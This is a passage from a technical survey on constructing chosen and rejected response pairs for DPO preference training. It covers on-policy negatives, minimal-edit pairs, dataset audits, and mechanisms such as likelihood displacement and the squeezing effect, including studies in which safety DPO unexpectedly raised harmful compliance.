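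In 2024, Tajwar and colleagues argued that preference training should use imperfect answers from the model itself. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites their work among several studies suggesting that learning from fresh samples often beats learning from a fixed set, though the paper also defends fixed sets. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, explains that fixed sets can fall short because some errors arise only after the model has written an unusual opening of its own, which a curated pair never contains.

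In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) trained three 7B to 8B models to counsel clients who argue against changing a habit such as heavy drinking. A counselor can fail by confronting the client or by capitulating and dropping the subject. Before this training, the models confronted the client in 24% to 60% of their answers but capitulated in only 3% to 8.5%.

Chen and colleagues kept the chosen responses fixed and varied only the type of failure in the rejected ones. Rejecting confrontational responses changed the models' behavior, while rejecting capitulating ones had no significant effect. They also tried rejected responses written by a stronger model that was asked to play a bad counselor. With DPO, the trained model learned to rank about 80% of these training pairs correctly, but its own answers stayed the same because training had lowered the probability of responses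 it would never have produced.

This result is stronger evidence for on-policy negatives than the code experiments are against them, at least for a trait like tone. However, the training set covered only 298 points in conversations, and beta was 0.5, which keeps the model close to its starting point. Chen and colleagues also give no scores for the scripted version.

Models that learned not to confront clients also became less persistent about the change that the client had come to discuss. A judge comparing the trained model with the untrained Qwen3-8B preferred the trained model's respect for the client's autonomy 61% of the time, but its persistence only 40% of the time. Confrontation and persistence often occur in the same sentence, so training against confrontation also reduced persistence. A near miss that confronts the client less than a clear failure does, but pursues the goal as firmly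 as the chosen response, might have reduced confrontation without reducing persistence.

Developers already use models' own mistakes as rejected responses when a correct answer is available. *From Oracle to Noisy Context* (2026) describes a speech recognition model that still made occasional errors after SFT. For the recordings it got wrong, the chosen response was the true transcript and the rejected response was the model's faulty one. This works well for near misses because the true transcript shows which response is correct, and the remaining errors are the ones the developer wants to remove.

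### Picking the most likely wrong answer

RoseRAG, a method from 2025, does the opposite of what Cai and colleagues recommend. It trains small models to answer questions using retrieved documents, some of which are irrelevant. According to Tian, Dong and colleagues (2026) in *RIMS*, it pairs the preferred answer that is least likely under the model with the most likely of the other answers.

Tian and colleagues object that this rule discards all the other answers and selects the pair only once, before training changes which answers are hard. Their method, RIMS, keeps every answer and recalculates its influence at each step. A rejected answer's influence is proportional to its probability raised to a power, which the method can adjust during training. This is the same softmax as in InfoNCE, with log-probability in place of similarity. If three rejected answers have log-probabilities of −20,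 −22 and −30 and the power at some step is 1, they have about 88%, 12% and almost none of the influence. Tian and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on four question-answering benchmarks.

Those results don't settle whether likely rejected responses are better, because RIMS changes more than the choice of negative. The rule also has two weaknesses. It uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which falls as an answer gets longer. Everything else being equal, it will pick long preferred answers and short rejected ones, and the model may learn to write at length. (Cai and colleagues avoided this by averaging over tokens and matching lengths.)

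The other weakness is false negatives, rejected answers that are correct. In RIMS, the model writes the preferred answers after being given the correct answer, and Tian and colleagues keep only those that reach it. The model writes the rejected answers without that help, and Tian and colleagues don't describe checking that they are wrong. A competent model's most likely answer is often correct, so favoring likely answers as the rejected ones makes false negatives more common.

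### When a clear failure teaches only a shallow rule

Using clear failures as rejected responses can teach a model the wrong feature, a problem that none of the coding experiments would reveal. The model can use any feature that differs between an obviously bad answer and a good one to tell them apart, and the easiest one to learn may not be the one that matters. Suppose every chosen response in a safety dataset opens with an apology, and every rejected one explains how to commit a crime. The model can lower the loss by learning to apologize. It might then refuse a harmless question about how to kill a frozen computer process, and comply with a dangerous request once a user gets it past the opening sentence. Cai and colleagues cite 2025 work in which Yifan Wang and colleagues found that safety pairs written by several models can teach superficial shortcuts of this kind.

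Unit tests leave less room for shortcuts because a program either passes or fails. A developer training a model on tone or safety can't rely on such a test and needs some near misses among the rejected responses, such as a polite answer that reveals a dangerous detail or a refusal to answer a harmless question.

### Which conditions could decide

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they differ in several conditions that probably matter:

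- **What the student still gets wrong.** A student that makes basic errors needs rejected responses that contain them. A near miss becomes useful once the student gets everything else right.
- **Whether the model makes the mistake at all.** Chen and colleagues found that rejecting a rare failure changed nothing. A developer can check this cheaply by sampling a few hundred answers before building any pairs.
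- **Whether anyone can verify the label.** Hard negatives are much safer with unit tests or a true transcript than with a judge that struggles to separate close answers.
- **Whether the developer refreshes the rejected responses.** The argument for on-policy negatives is strongest at the first step and weakens as the model changes.
- **How people will use the model.** In the code experiments, the source mattered most for sampled answers and least for the single most likely one.

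The choice of rejected response may also matter less than any of these studies suggests. Pan and colleagues argue that its quality isn't always critical, and the largest difference between sources in the code experiments was about six points.

For the developer who wants a warmer assistant, these conditions favor using the model's own blunt answers as the rejected responses. A model that is never cruel has little to learn from a cruel answer, even though one would be easy to write and label. If the blunt answers are hard to rank by warmth, the developer could have a smaller model answer the same prompts and keep only the answers that are clearly colder than the chosen ones.

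## Keeping the rest of the pair alike, and checking the set

A smaller model's answers may be colder than the chosen ones, but they will probably also be shorter, less accurate and formatted differently. The label only records which answer won. If two answers differ in ten ways, any one of those differences or any combination of them could explain the label, which makes 1,023 possible explanations. The DPO gradient pushes the model toward everything that distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one.

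An incidental difference between the answers averages out over many pairs only if it is unrelated to the label. If the warmer answer is longer in 80% of the pairs and shorter in the other 20%, 60% of the training effect on length remains (80% minus 20%).

The developer can also remove incidental differences by editing. In 2019, Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues asked people to change film reviews just enough to reverse their sentiment, and called the result counterfactually augmented data. Classifiers trained on the original and edited reviews together relied less on words that merely tend to appear alongside praise or criticism.

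### Revising the model's own answer

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues applied this idea to preference pairs in a method called CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions). The model being trained, Llama 3 8B Instruct, answers a prompt, and its answer becomes the rejected response. GPT-4 Turbo then revises that answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging, but is told to copy everything that doesn't need correcting. The revision becomes the chosen response.

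The table shows how alike the two answers in a pair were for CLAIR and three other ways of making pairs, all using the same 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. Token overlap is the share of the pair's distinct tokens that appear in both answers. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one answer into the other.

| Pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response | Token overlap | Edit distance |
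|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4 Turbo's revision | Llama's answer | 43.1% | 1,108 |
| On-policy judged | Better of two Llama answers | The other one | 39.1% | 1,258 |
| Off-policy judged | Better of two answers from other models | The other one | 18.1% | 1,203 |
| Stronger, unrevised | GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | Llama's answer | 24.4% | 1,607 |

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues say that CLAIR has the best contrasts "by a wide margin". That is true of its token overlap compared with the last two rows, but its edit distance is only 12% lower than that of two ordinary samples from Llama. The revisions were not very minimal. In one printed example, a user gives Llama a table of five restaurants, and Llama counts two in Paris when there are three. The revision corrects the number, but it also adds a remark about Paris as a "culinary capital" and drops Llama's closing question.

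The paper calls CLAIR's pairs both "more contrastive" and "minimally contrastive". The two terms are compatible, because "more contrastive" means that the difference the label is about stands out more clearly, and "minimally contrastive" means that the answers differ in few other ways. Both describe pairs in which a large share of the total difference is on the target attribute, so neither is a reason to make two answers as different as possible.

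### What happened when the stronger answer was left unrevised

The fourth set of pairs directly tests wide contrast without control. Its chosen responses come from the same strong model as CLAIR's, and its rejected responses also come from Llama. The only difference is that the strong model writes its own responses instead of revising Llama's.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained on each set for 18 epochs (passes through the data) and tested the model after every epoch. Their main tests were the June 2024 and August 2024 versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Before training, Llama scored 41.45% on the June version and 40.5% on the August version. The table gives the change in points at the best of the 18 checkpoints, with the average over all 18 in parentheses. APO-zero, one of the paper's own losses, explicitly raises the probability of the chosen response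 and lowers that of the rejected one.

| Pairs | DPO, June | APO-zero, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | +0.55 (−1.68) | +7.65 (+2.93) | +5.05 (+2.77) | +5.95 (+4.39) |
| On-policy judged | +4.00 (+0.56) | +4.65 (+0.02) | +5.20 (+2.71) | +5.35 (+2.19) |
| Off-policy judged | +1.10 (−0.74) | +0.80 (−1.99) | +4.30 (+2.85) | +4.65 (+1.26) |
| Stronger, unrevised | −5.00 (−6.94) | −1.70 (−2.72) | −3.10 (−4.40) | −4.85 (−12.02) |

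Training Llama to prefer GPT-4 Turbo's unrevised answers over its own left it worse than it started at every checkpoint, with both losses and on both sets of questions. The quality of GPT-4 Turbo's answers can't explain the damage, because plain SFT on them raised the June score by up to 2.45 points and the August score by up to 5.05. This is the best evidence in the paper that uncontrolled differences between the two answers do harm.

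The evidence that CLAIR is better than ordinary judged pairs is weaker, and its advantage depends on the loss and the test. The headline gain of 7.65 points comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen on the same questions that measured the gain. The average gain over that run was 2.93. More than half of the 7.65 points came from the TriviaQA questions, while the score on the MMLU questions fell from 43.7 to 39.0. With DPO, CLAIR did worse than on-policy judged pairs in June and about the same in August. On-policy judged pairs also had the best result on AlpacaEval 2, although D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trust that benchmark less because it has no known answers.

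D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked log-probabilities on held-out pairs during training and found very similar curves for CLAIR, which helped the model, and for the unrevised answers, which damaged it. A developer therefore can't detect the damage from these curves and has to look for incidental differences in the texts themselves.

CLAIR also leaves one incidental difference between the two responses. GPT-4 Turbo revises only the chosen response in each pair, so any pattern its revisions add always appears on the chosen side. A developer could counter this by also having GPT-4 Turbo make some good answers worse and using those as rejected responses.

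### Small edits for a reward model

*RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used minimal edits to train a reward model. A teacher model is given a rejected response and a better answer that it wrote itself. It explains what is wrong with the rejected response, then changes that response as little as possible to make it as good as the better answer. In the paper's example, a user asks for the last element of a Python list. The rejected response says to use `L[0]`, and the revision changes this to `L[-1]` and leaves every other word the same.

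The student was a 3B Qwen model, trained with 10,000 prompts. With GPT-4o as the teacher, adding the edited pairs raised the student's accuracy on RewardBench from 72.7% to 76.8%, and on RM-Bench from 57.3% to 58.8%. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, the gains were 3.0 and 2.0 points. Zhou and colleagues added the edited pairs to the ordinary ones without replacing any, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

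RM-Bench's scores by difficulty are more informative than its average. In its easy comparisons, the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in its hard ones, the wrong answer does. With GPT-4o as the teacher, the edited pairs raised accuracy on the hard comparisons from 19.0% to 34.6% and lowered it on the easy ones from 90.9% to 79.8%. This pattern suggests that the reward model had come to rely less on style, since more data alone would be unlikely to produce it. The model still preferred the wrong answer in about two-thirds of the hard comparisons.

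Zhou and colleagues also found that nearly identical answers are hard to score. When the teacher scored an edited pair without context, it often gave them tied or almost equal scores. They solved this by showing the teacher the rejected response's earlier score and the record of the revision. The reward model trained on the resulting scores did better on RewardBench (78.7% against 75.8%). But a judge that has been shown which answer was revised can't independently check that the revision is better.

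### Safety training with answers from several models

Uncontrolled differences can do much more damage in safety training. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset, varying only where the two answers came from. They then gave each model 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set. GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a score of 5 counted as a successful attack. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks.

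| Model | GPT-4o's answer over the model's own | Larger open model's answer over the model's own | Best over worst from 11 models | Dataset's own human-labeled pairs | Best over worst of the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53 | 47 | 25 | 22 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 50 | 30 | 27 | 16 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 30 | 33 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 52 | 62 | 5 | 25 | 3 |
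| Qwen2 7B | 66 | 69 | 30 | 35 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66 | 68 | 39 | 41 | 29 |

A reward model picked the best and worst answers. On average, attacks succeeded 54% of the time after training on pairs in which GPT-4o wrote the preferred answer and the model wrote the rejected one, and 14% of the time when the model wrote both. Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the problem. When Wang and colleagues built pairs in the same ways from general prompts, each model's average score on five knowledge and reasoning tests differed by at most two points between methods.

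Wang and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts. When GPT-4o's answers were the chosen responses, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could tell the chosen and rejected responses apart almost perfectly. When both responses came from the model itself, the loss fell slowly and the classifier's scores for the two sides overlapped. Across all the models and datasets, attacks succeeded least often when the two sides were moderately easy to separate. Wang and colleagues suggest that pairs the classifier can't separate at all may provide too weak a safety signal or have contradictory labels.

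They didn't identify the shortcut. They tried three repairs on a related set, which paired human-chosen answers from the original dataset with the model's own. The attack success rate with that set was 51% before the repairs. Matching the average length of the two sides gave 49%. Removing stray formatting, such as "User:" and "Assistant:" markers, gave 60%. Keeping only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt gave 53%.

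Wrong labels could explain much of the same pattern. All six models had already had some safety training, so they presumably refused some of the 10,000 prompts. The rule that GPT-4o's answer is always better would mark even a good refusal as rejected, and none of the three repairs would correct that. The sets labeled by a reward model would have less of this problem, and they did much better. Both explanations are reasons not to label safety pairs by source, but only the shortcut explanation is a reason not to mix models when a competent judge picks the winner.

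The advantage of using only the model's own answers over using the pool of 11 models also depends on the measure. Wang and colleagues report a second, keyword-based success rate, which counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a list of stock refusal phrases. By that measure, the pool did at least as well for all six models. Training a model to prefer GPT-4o's answers over its own still did badly for five of the six.

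Geng and colleagues also saw resistance to jailbreaks fall after training on pairs labeled by model size, while scores on general benchmarks improved. A developer who builds pairs from two models to improve general skills should therefore test the trained model's safety, even if the pairs have nothing to do with safety.

### Measuring how much of the difference is useful

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a single number for a pair, the distance-calibrated reward margin. It divides the quality gap by the total difference between the answers:

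$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_c - r_r) - 0.5}{d_{\text{edit}} + d_{\text{prob}} + 1}$$

- $r_c$ and $r_r$ are an outside reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses. The numerator is zero when they are equal and negative when the rejected response scores higher.
- $d_{\text{edit}}$ is the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other.
- $d_{\text{prob}}$ is the absolute difference between the two answers' log-probabilities under the reference model.

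A high value means that the answers differ a lot in quality for how little they differ overall.

Huang and Goyal built several datasets from the 60,000 prompts in UltraFeedback and trained small models on them with DPO. The table gives each dataset's average DCRM, in units of 0.00001, and the LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after training.

| Pairs | DCRM, Llama 2 7B | LC win rate | DCRM, Llama 3.2 1B | LC win rate |
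|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 12.6 | – | 14.2 |
| Best over worst of the student's own answers | 4.54 | 22.4 | 7.53 | 22.8 |
| Best over worst of Gemma 2 9B's answers | 2.87 | 15.9 | 3.15 | 24.6 |
| Best over worst of Mistral 7B's answers | 1.59 | 15.5 | 1.68 | 19.4 |
| Gemma against Mistral, labeled by reward model | 1.13 | 14.1 | 1.17 | 20.0 |
| Gemma against Mistral, Gemma always chosen | 0.43 | 13.3 | 0.44 | 10.3 |

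The last two rows are the cleanest comparison because they use the same texts. The reward model preferred Gemma's answer about 70% of the time, so always choosing Gemma reverses roughly 30% of the labels. For Llama 3.2, always choosing Gemma cut the LC win rate in half, to below its starting value. It also meant that Gemma's style perfectly predicted the label. Huang and Goyal found more emojis in Gemma's answers than in Mistral's, and the trained model picked up the stylistic differences. The experiment can't separate the effect of the reversed labels from that of the style.

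Across a larger collection of datasets, DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement in LC win rate, compared with 0.43 for the quality gap alone and −0.51 and −0.55 for the two distances. DCRM is still only a rough guide, since it accounts for about a third of the variation in improvement. The benefit also leveled off above a DCRM value of about 7.5 in the table's units.

Developers can also use DCRM to choose pairs from answers they already have. Picking the pair with the highest DCRM, instead of the widest quality gap, raised Llama 3.2's LC win rate from 22.8 to 24.8 with pairs from its own answers and from 19.4 to 21.7 with pairs from Mistral's. For Llama 2 with its own answers, the win rate rose only from 22.36 to 22.41. When Huang and Goyal removed the edit distance from the formula in that last setting, the win rate was 24.0. When they removed the quality gap, the rule picked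 the two most similar answers and the win rate dropped to 14.8, because similarity is useful only when the pair still differs on what the developer wants to teach.

They asked GPT-4o-mini to name the three most prominent differences between the answers in each of 200 pairs per dataset. Even in the best datasets, only about 43% of the differences both concerned something relevant, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, and favored the chosen response. They then compared the models' answers before and after training in the same way. The more often a difference appeared in the training pairs, the more often it appeared in the model's new answers. This was true of irrelevant differences, such as tone, as well as relevant ones, as expected from the credit assignment problem.

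The formula has two weaknesses for a developer with a narrow target. Edit distance grows with length, so DCRM favors short answers even when two long ones share a larger proportion of their text. The numerator also comes from a general reward model, which may not measure the trait in question, so a developer who wants to teach warmth needs a score for warmth instead.

### What an audit of public datasets found

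Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked five public preference datasets with an independent reward model in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 pairs, the reward model agreed with only 70% to 80% of the labels. Some of the disagreements must be the reward model's mistakes. If it is wrong on 10% of pairs, and its errors are independent of the labeling errors, 75% agreement implies that about 19% of the labels are wrong.

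It agreed more often with the labels in the fifth dataset, which consists of code. But in some pairs in that dataset, the two programs do the same thing and the chosen one just has more comments. Such a pair is nearly a minimal edit and its label is consistent, but it can only teach the model to write more comments.

Djuhera and colleagues then built a cleaner mixture from all five sets. They kept pairs with well-written prompts, a chosen response that the reward model preferred, and a high score for that response. Their first version beat the Tülu 3 pairs on average but did slightly worse at following instructions, because the filter had removed many of the prompts that teach this. They restored some of those prompts, along with more mathematics and code. The final mixture was 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 set and raised the average over 14 benchmarks from 54.0 to 56.0 for a Llama model and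 from 59.6 to 62.1 for a Qwen model. Developers should therefore compare the mix of prompts before and after filtering.

### An audit of 200 pairs, worked through

This example and its numbers are invented. A developer wants a model to admit uncertainty and has 200 questions that the model can't answer reliably, such as how many people attended a small town's fair in 1953. For each question, the rejected response is the model's own confident guess, and the chosen response comes from a larger model that the developer has told to admit uncertainty. The developer checks the set in four steps, starting with the one that takes the least effort.

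To compute DCRM, the developer has a judge score how honestly each answer expresses uncertainty. The typical pair has a score difference of 1.2, an edit distance of 180 tokens and a log-probability difference of 60, so its DCRM is (0.769 − 0.5)/241, or 0.0011. This value is hard to interpret alone because it depends on the judge's scale, so the developer makes a few trial pairs by minimal editing for comparison. For the question about the fair, the model's guess is "About 12,000 people attended. The local newspaper's archive may have the official figure." The edited version replaces the first sentence with "I don't know how many people attended." The typical trial pair has a smaller score difference, 0.9, but its edit distance is only 25 tokens and its log-probability difference is only 15. Its DCRM is 0.0051, more than four times that of the typical original pair.

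The developer checks how well length predicts the label. The longer answer is the chosen one in 158 of the 200 pairs, or 79%. If length were unrelated to the label, the count would fall between 86 and 114 about 95% of the time. A count of 42 would be just as bad, since the shorter answer would usually be chosen. Admitting uncertainty takes some words, so the developer decides to have the admission replace the confident claim instead of being added to it.

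The developer trains a simple classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones using only their word counts, without the prompt. It learns from 160 pairs and is tested on the other 40, and the developer rotates the groups until every pair has been tested once. The classifier ranks the chosen response higher in 194 of the 200 pairs, or 97%. Some of this accuracy is legitimate, because the developer wants to teach phrases such as "I don't know". But after the developer deletes those phrases from all the answers, the classifier is still right for 182 pairs. Its most useful remaining clues are bullet points and the word "however", which are characteristic of the larger model's writing.

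The 97% also points to a problem with the design. Whether an answer should admit uncertainty depends on the question, so nobody should be able to pick the better answer reliably without reading the question. Here they can, because the set contains only questions the model can't answer. A model trained on it could learn to say "I don't know" to every question.

The developer draws 50 pairs, shuffles the order of the answers, hides the labels and judges by hand which answer is better on the target attribute alone. The new judgments match 41 labels, reverse 5 and find no difference in 4 pairs. The reversals suggest that about 10% of the labels are wrong, although the true figure could be anywhere from 3% to 22%. In most of the reversed pairs, the larger model had opened with a disclaimer and then confidently stated an invented number. For minimally edited pairs, highlighting the words that differ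 helps, as long as it doesn't show which answer was edited.

The developer rebuilds the set with new questions, half of which the model can't answer and half of which it answers correctly. For the first half, the chosen response is a minimal edit of the model's guess. For the second half, the chosen response is the model's plain answer, and the rejected response is an edit that adds needless doubt. The same editor now writes the chosen response in half of the pairs and the rejected response in the other half, so the editor's habits no longer predict the label.

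| Check (invented figures) | First set | Rebuilt set |
|---|---|---|
| DCRM of a typical pair | 0.0011 | 0.0051 |
| Longer answer is the chosen one | 158 of 200 | 106 of 200 |
| Classifier without the prompt is right | 194 of 200 | 112 of 200 |
| The same, without uncertainty phrases | 182 of 200 | 108 of 200 |
| Labels reversed by hand | 5 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

A classifier that learns from only 160 pairs could miss a subtle shortcut, so 112 out of 200 is reassuring but doesn't prove that the set has none. None of these checks would reliably catch a trait that is spread too thinly to see in the texts, like the sycophancy that Blank and colleagues traced to Olmo 3's pairs. To catch such a trait, the developer has to train a small pilot model and test its behavior.

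The one pair with a reversed label in the rebuilt set comes from a question the model answered wrongly, so the model's confident answer should not have been the chosen response. The developer removes that pair and checks the other 99 plain answers against a reference.

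## Choosing the training loss and watching what it does to the chosen response

A clean set of pairs can still train a model badly, because the DPO loss depends only on how much the log-probability of the chosen response rises relative to that of the rejected one. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and that of the rejected response by 10. The chosen response gains 8 relative to the rejected one, so with beta at 0.1 the margin rises from 0 to 0.8 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37. The loss would be the same if the chosen response had risen by 4 and the rejected one had fallen by 4, but in the first case the model has become about seven times less likely to write the answer the developer wanted.

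In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement. By their definition, it occurs when the loss on a dataset improves but the average log-probability of its chosen responses falls.

### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all answers sum to one, so when both answers in a pair become less likely, others must become more likely. This displacement is benign if those other answers are about as good as the chosen one. Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic if they are much worse, such as answers with the opposite meaning.

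They looked for it in the simplest setting they could find. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to agree or disagree in a single token. They first trained three models with SFT to produce the preferred token, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows averages over ten such runs, including the lowest probability the chosen token reached during training.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Some tokens that gained |
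|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

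When the chosen and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, the probability mostly went to harmless variants of the chosen token. When they had similar meanings, much of it went to tokens that meant the opposite.

This follows from how a model picks a token. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state, and compares this with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. A token is more likely when its vector matches the hidden state more closely. When each answer in the pair is a single token, DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Every other token becomes more or less likely depending on how well its vector matches that difference.

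Suppose, with invented numbers, that "No" is (1, 0) and "Never" is (1, 1), where the first number stands for disagreement and the second for something else. "No" minus "Never" is (0, −1), so disagreement cancels out. If "Yes" is (−1, −1), its dot product with that difference is +1, and it gains probability. The near-miss code example worked the same way, because the model can't learn from a pair what its two answers have in common.

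For longer answers, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden states over all the tokens of each answer. If the totals are $H_c$ for the chosen response and $H_r$ for the rejected one, their similarity score, CHES, is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly. Computing the score takes one pass over the data and no training. The test used five groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and ran DPO on each group separately. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. The edit distance between the answers didn't predict the fall.

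Length may explain some of this success. Almost all the products of hidden states are positive in current models, so a pair with a long rejected response tends to get a high score. Razin and colleagues switched to a length-corrected version of the score when filtering data.

### How training to refuse produced compliance

In a safety experiment, Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt from Gemma 2B or Llama 3 8B, both already trained to refuse some requests. They used a judge model to mark refusals as preferred over other answers, and a reward model to break ties. Training on these pairs with DPO should have increased refusals, but on the training prompts it cut Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops were similar on held-out prompts.

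For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Training on such a pair lowers the probability of one refusal relative to the other, and if both become less likely, an answer that complies can become more likely. Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two compliant answers both had high similarity scores, and training on either kind alone also reduced refusals.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores prevented the damage and increased refusals. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals fell again above that. A developer who already has a judge for refusals could try the simpler filter of dropping every pair in which both answers refuse or both comply.

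This qualifies Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that a model's own answers make the safest pairs. They paired the best and worst of several answers, which would pair two refusals less often than choosing two answers at random does.

### When the two gradients overlap

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* explains the same problem through gradients and calls it gradient entanglement. One DPO step moves the parameters along the difference vector, $g_c - g_r$. To first order, the two log-probabilities then change by

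$$\Delta\log\pi(y_c) \approx C\big(\lVert g_c\rVert^2 - \langle g_c,g_r\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_r) \approx C\big(\langle g_c,g_r\rangle - \lVert g_r\rVert^2\big)$$

where $C$ is the learning rate times beta times the pair's current weight. The inner product $\langle g_c,g_r\rangle$ measures how far the two gradients overlap. The chosen response falls whenever the overlap exceeds the squared length of its own gradient. CHES applies the same test to hidden states, since it is positive exactly when $\langle H_c,H_r\rangle$ exceeds $\lVert H_c\rVert^2$.

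An invented example shows the three possible outcomes, with $C$ set to 1.

| $\lVert g_c\rVert^2$ | $\lVert g_r\rVert^2$ | Overlap | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | rises by 2 | falls by 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | falls by 1 | falls by 4 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | rises by 4 | rises by 1 |

In every row, the chosen response's lead over the rejected one grows, so the DPO loss improves. The rejected response often has the larger gradient, which is why developers usually see the probabilities of both responses fall. The last row is less common but could be worse in safety training, because the model becomes more likely to write the answer it is supposed to avoid.

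Answers that differ by a minimal edit overlap especially heavily, which can make DPO lower the probability of the chosen response. When two answers differ in one word and then continue identically, DPO makes the chosen version of that word more likely and barely changes the probability of the text before it. For each token after the word, DPO raises its probability in the chosen response and lowers it in the rejected response, where the context is almost identical. If the model already predicts those tokens more confidently in the chosen response, the downward push is stronger and the chosen response becomes less likely. This drop grows with the length of the shared ending.

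An experiment that trained GPT-2, a small older model, to label the sentiment of tweets confirmed this. The probability of the chosen response rose when the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative". It fell when the answers continued with "sentiment", and fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement".

So a developer who makes minimal edits should put the difference near the end of the answer where possible. The edit to the town fair answer does the opposite, since it changes the first sentence and keeps the second.

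For one-token answers, the probability of the chosen response rose in the GPT-2 test but fell in all of Razin and colleagues' runs. The models in those runs had already learned the chosen token through SFT and often gave it a probability close to 1, so it could fall much further than it could rise.

### Pushing down an answer the model would hardly ever write

Very different answers carry another risk, which Ren and Sutherland identified in 2024 and named the squeezing effect. It comes from the softmax, the function that turns a model's scores for each option into probabilities. A gradient step that lowers option $r$ changes the scores by

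$$\Delta s_r = -\eta\,(1-p_r), \qquad \Delta s_i = \eta\,p_i \ \text{ for every other option } i$$

where $p$ is an option's current probability and $\eta$ is the step size. The other options rise in proportion to their existing probability, so the most likely one gains the most. The table applies one step with $\eta = 1$ to four invented options.

| Option | Before | After lowering the unlikely option | After lowering the most likely option |
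|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 60% | 68.3% | 43.9% |
| Chosen | 30% | 25.3% | 44.2% |
| Another | 9% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| Unlikely | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Lowering the unlikely option's probability freed less than one percentage point, yet the chosen option lost almost five. The option that was already most likely gained more than those two amounts combined. Lowering the most likely option's probability instead raised the probability of every other option.

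DPO also raises the probability of the chosen response. At the first token where the two answers differ, they still share a context, so this upward push cancels the squeeze and only the scores of the chosen and rejected tokens change. Later tokens in the rejected response have their own contexts, where nothing balances the downward push. Updates made there can affect other text through the shared parameters.

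*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses the squeezing effect to explain why on-policy pairs often work better than off-policy ones. A rejected response that the model wrote itself is more likely to have high probability under the model, so lowering that probability squeezes the other answers less. For off-policy data, it suggests also training the model on the rejected responses before DPO, to make them less unlikely. This is counterintuitive, because the model first learns answers it should avoid, but the probabilities of other answers then fell more slowly during DPO.

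Two other papers support this account. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), on models that handle images as well as text, traces the squeeze to easy negatives. The loss on such a pair is already small, but the rejected response's part of the gradient can stay disproportionately large. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the squeeze to directions in which the loss curves steeply, because pushing down rejected responses makes the model's errors grow fastest there. To counter this, it uses an existing optimization method that steers training away from sharply curved regions. The paper uses "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" interchangeably, but separating them is more useful, since displacement is the fall in the chosen response's probability, and squeezing and gradient entanglement are two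 mechanisms that can cause it.

Lowering the probability of rejected responses still has a purpose. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) examined its effects separately from those of raising the probability of chosen responses. Lowering had no clear effect on the model's final behavior on prompts like those in training, but later in training it did shape behavior on unfamiliar prompts. The paper suggests that this may be part of why DPO generalizes better than SFT.

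### Can a pair avoid both problems?

Entanglement is a risk when the two answers look very similar to the model, and squeezing is a risk when the model is very unlikely to write the rejected one. These are separate properties, so reducing both risks doesn't require aiming for a moderate difference between the answers. A rejected response can be something the model often writes and still differ clearly from the chosen response on the target attribute. For the warm assistant, this again favors using the model's own blunt answers as the rejected responses.

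It is less certain how much harm squeezing does in practice. In the code experiments by Cai and colleagues, training with gibberish as the rejected response did no worse than SFT, though squeezing should have made gibberish the worst kind of rejected response. Unlikely rejected responses also did slightly better than likely ones.

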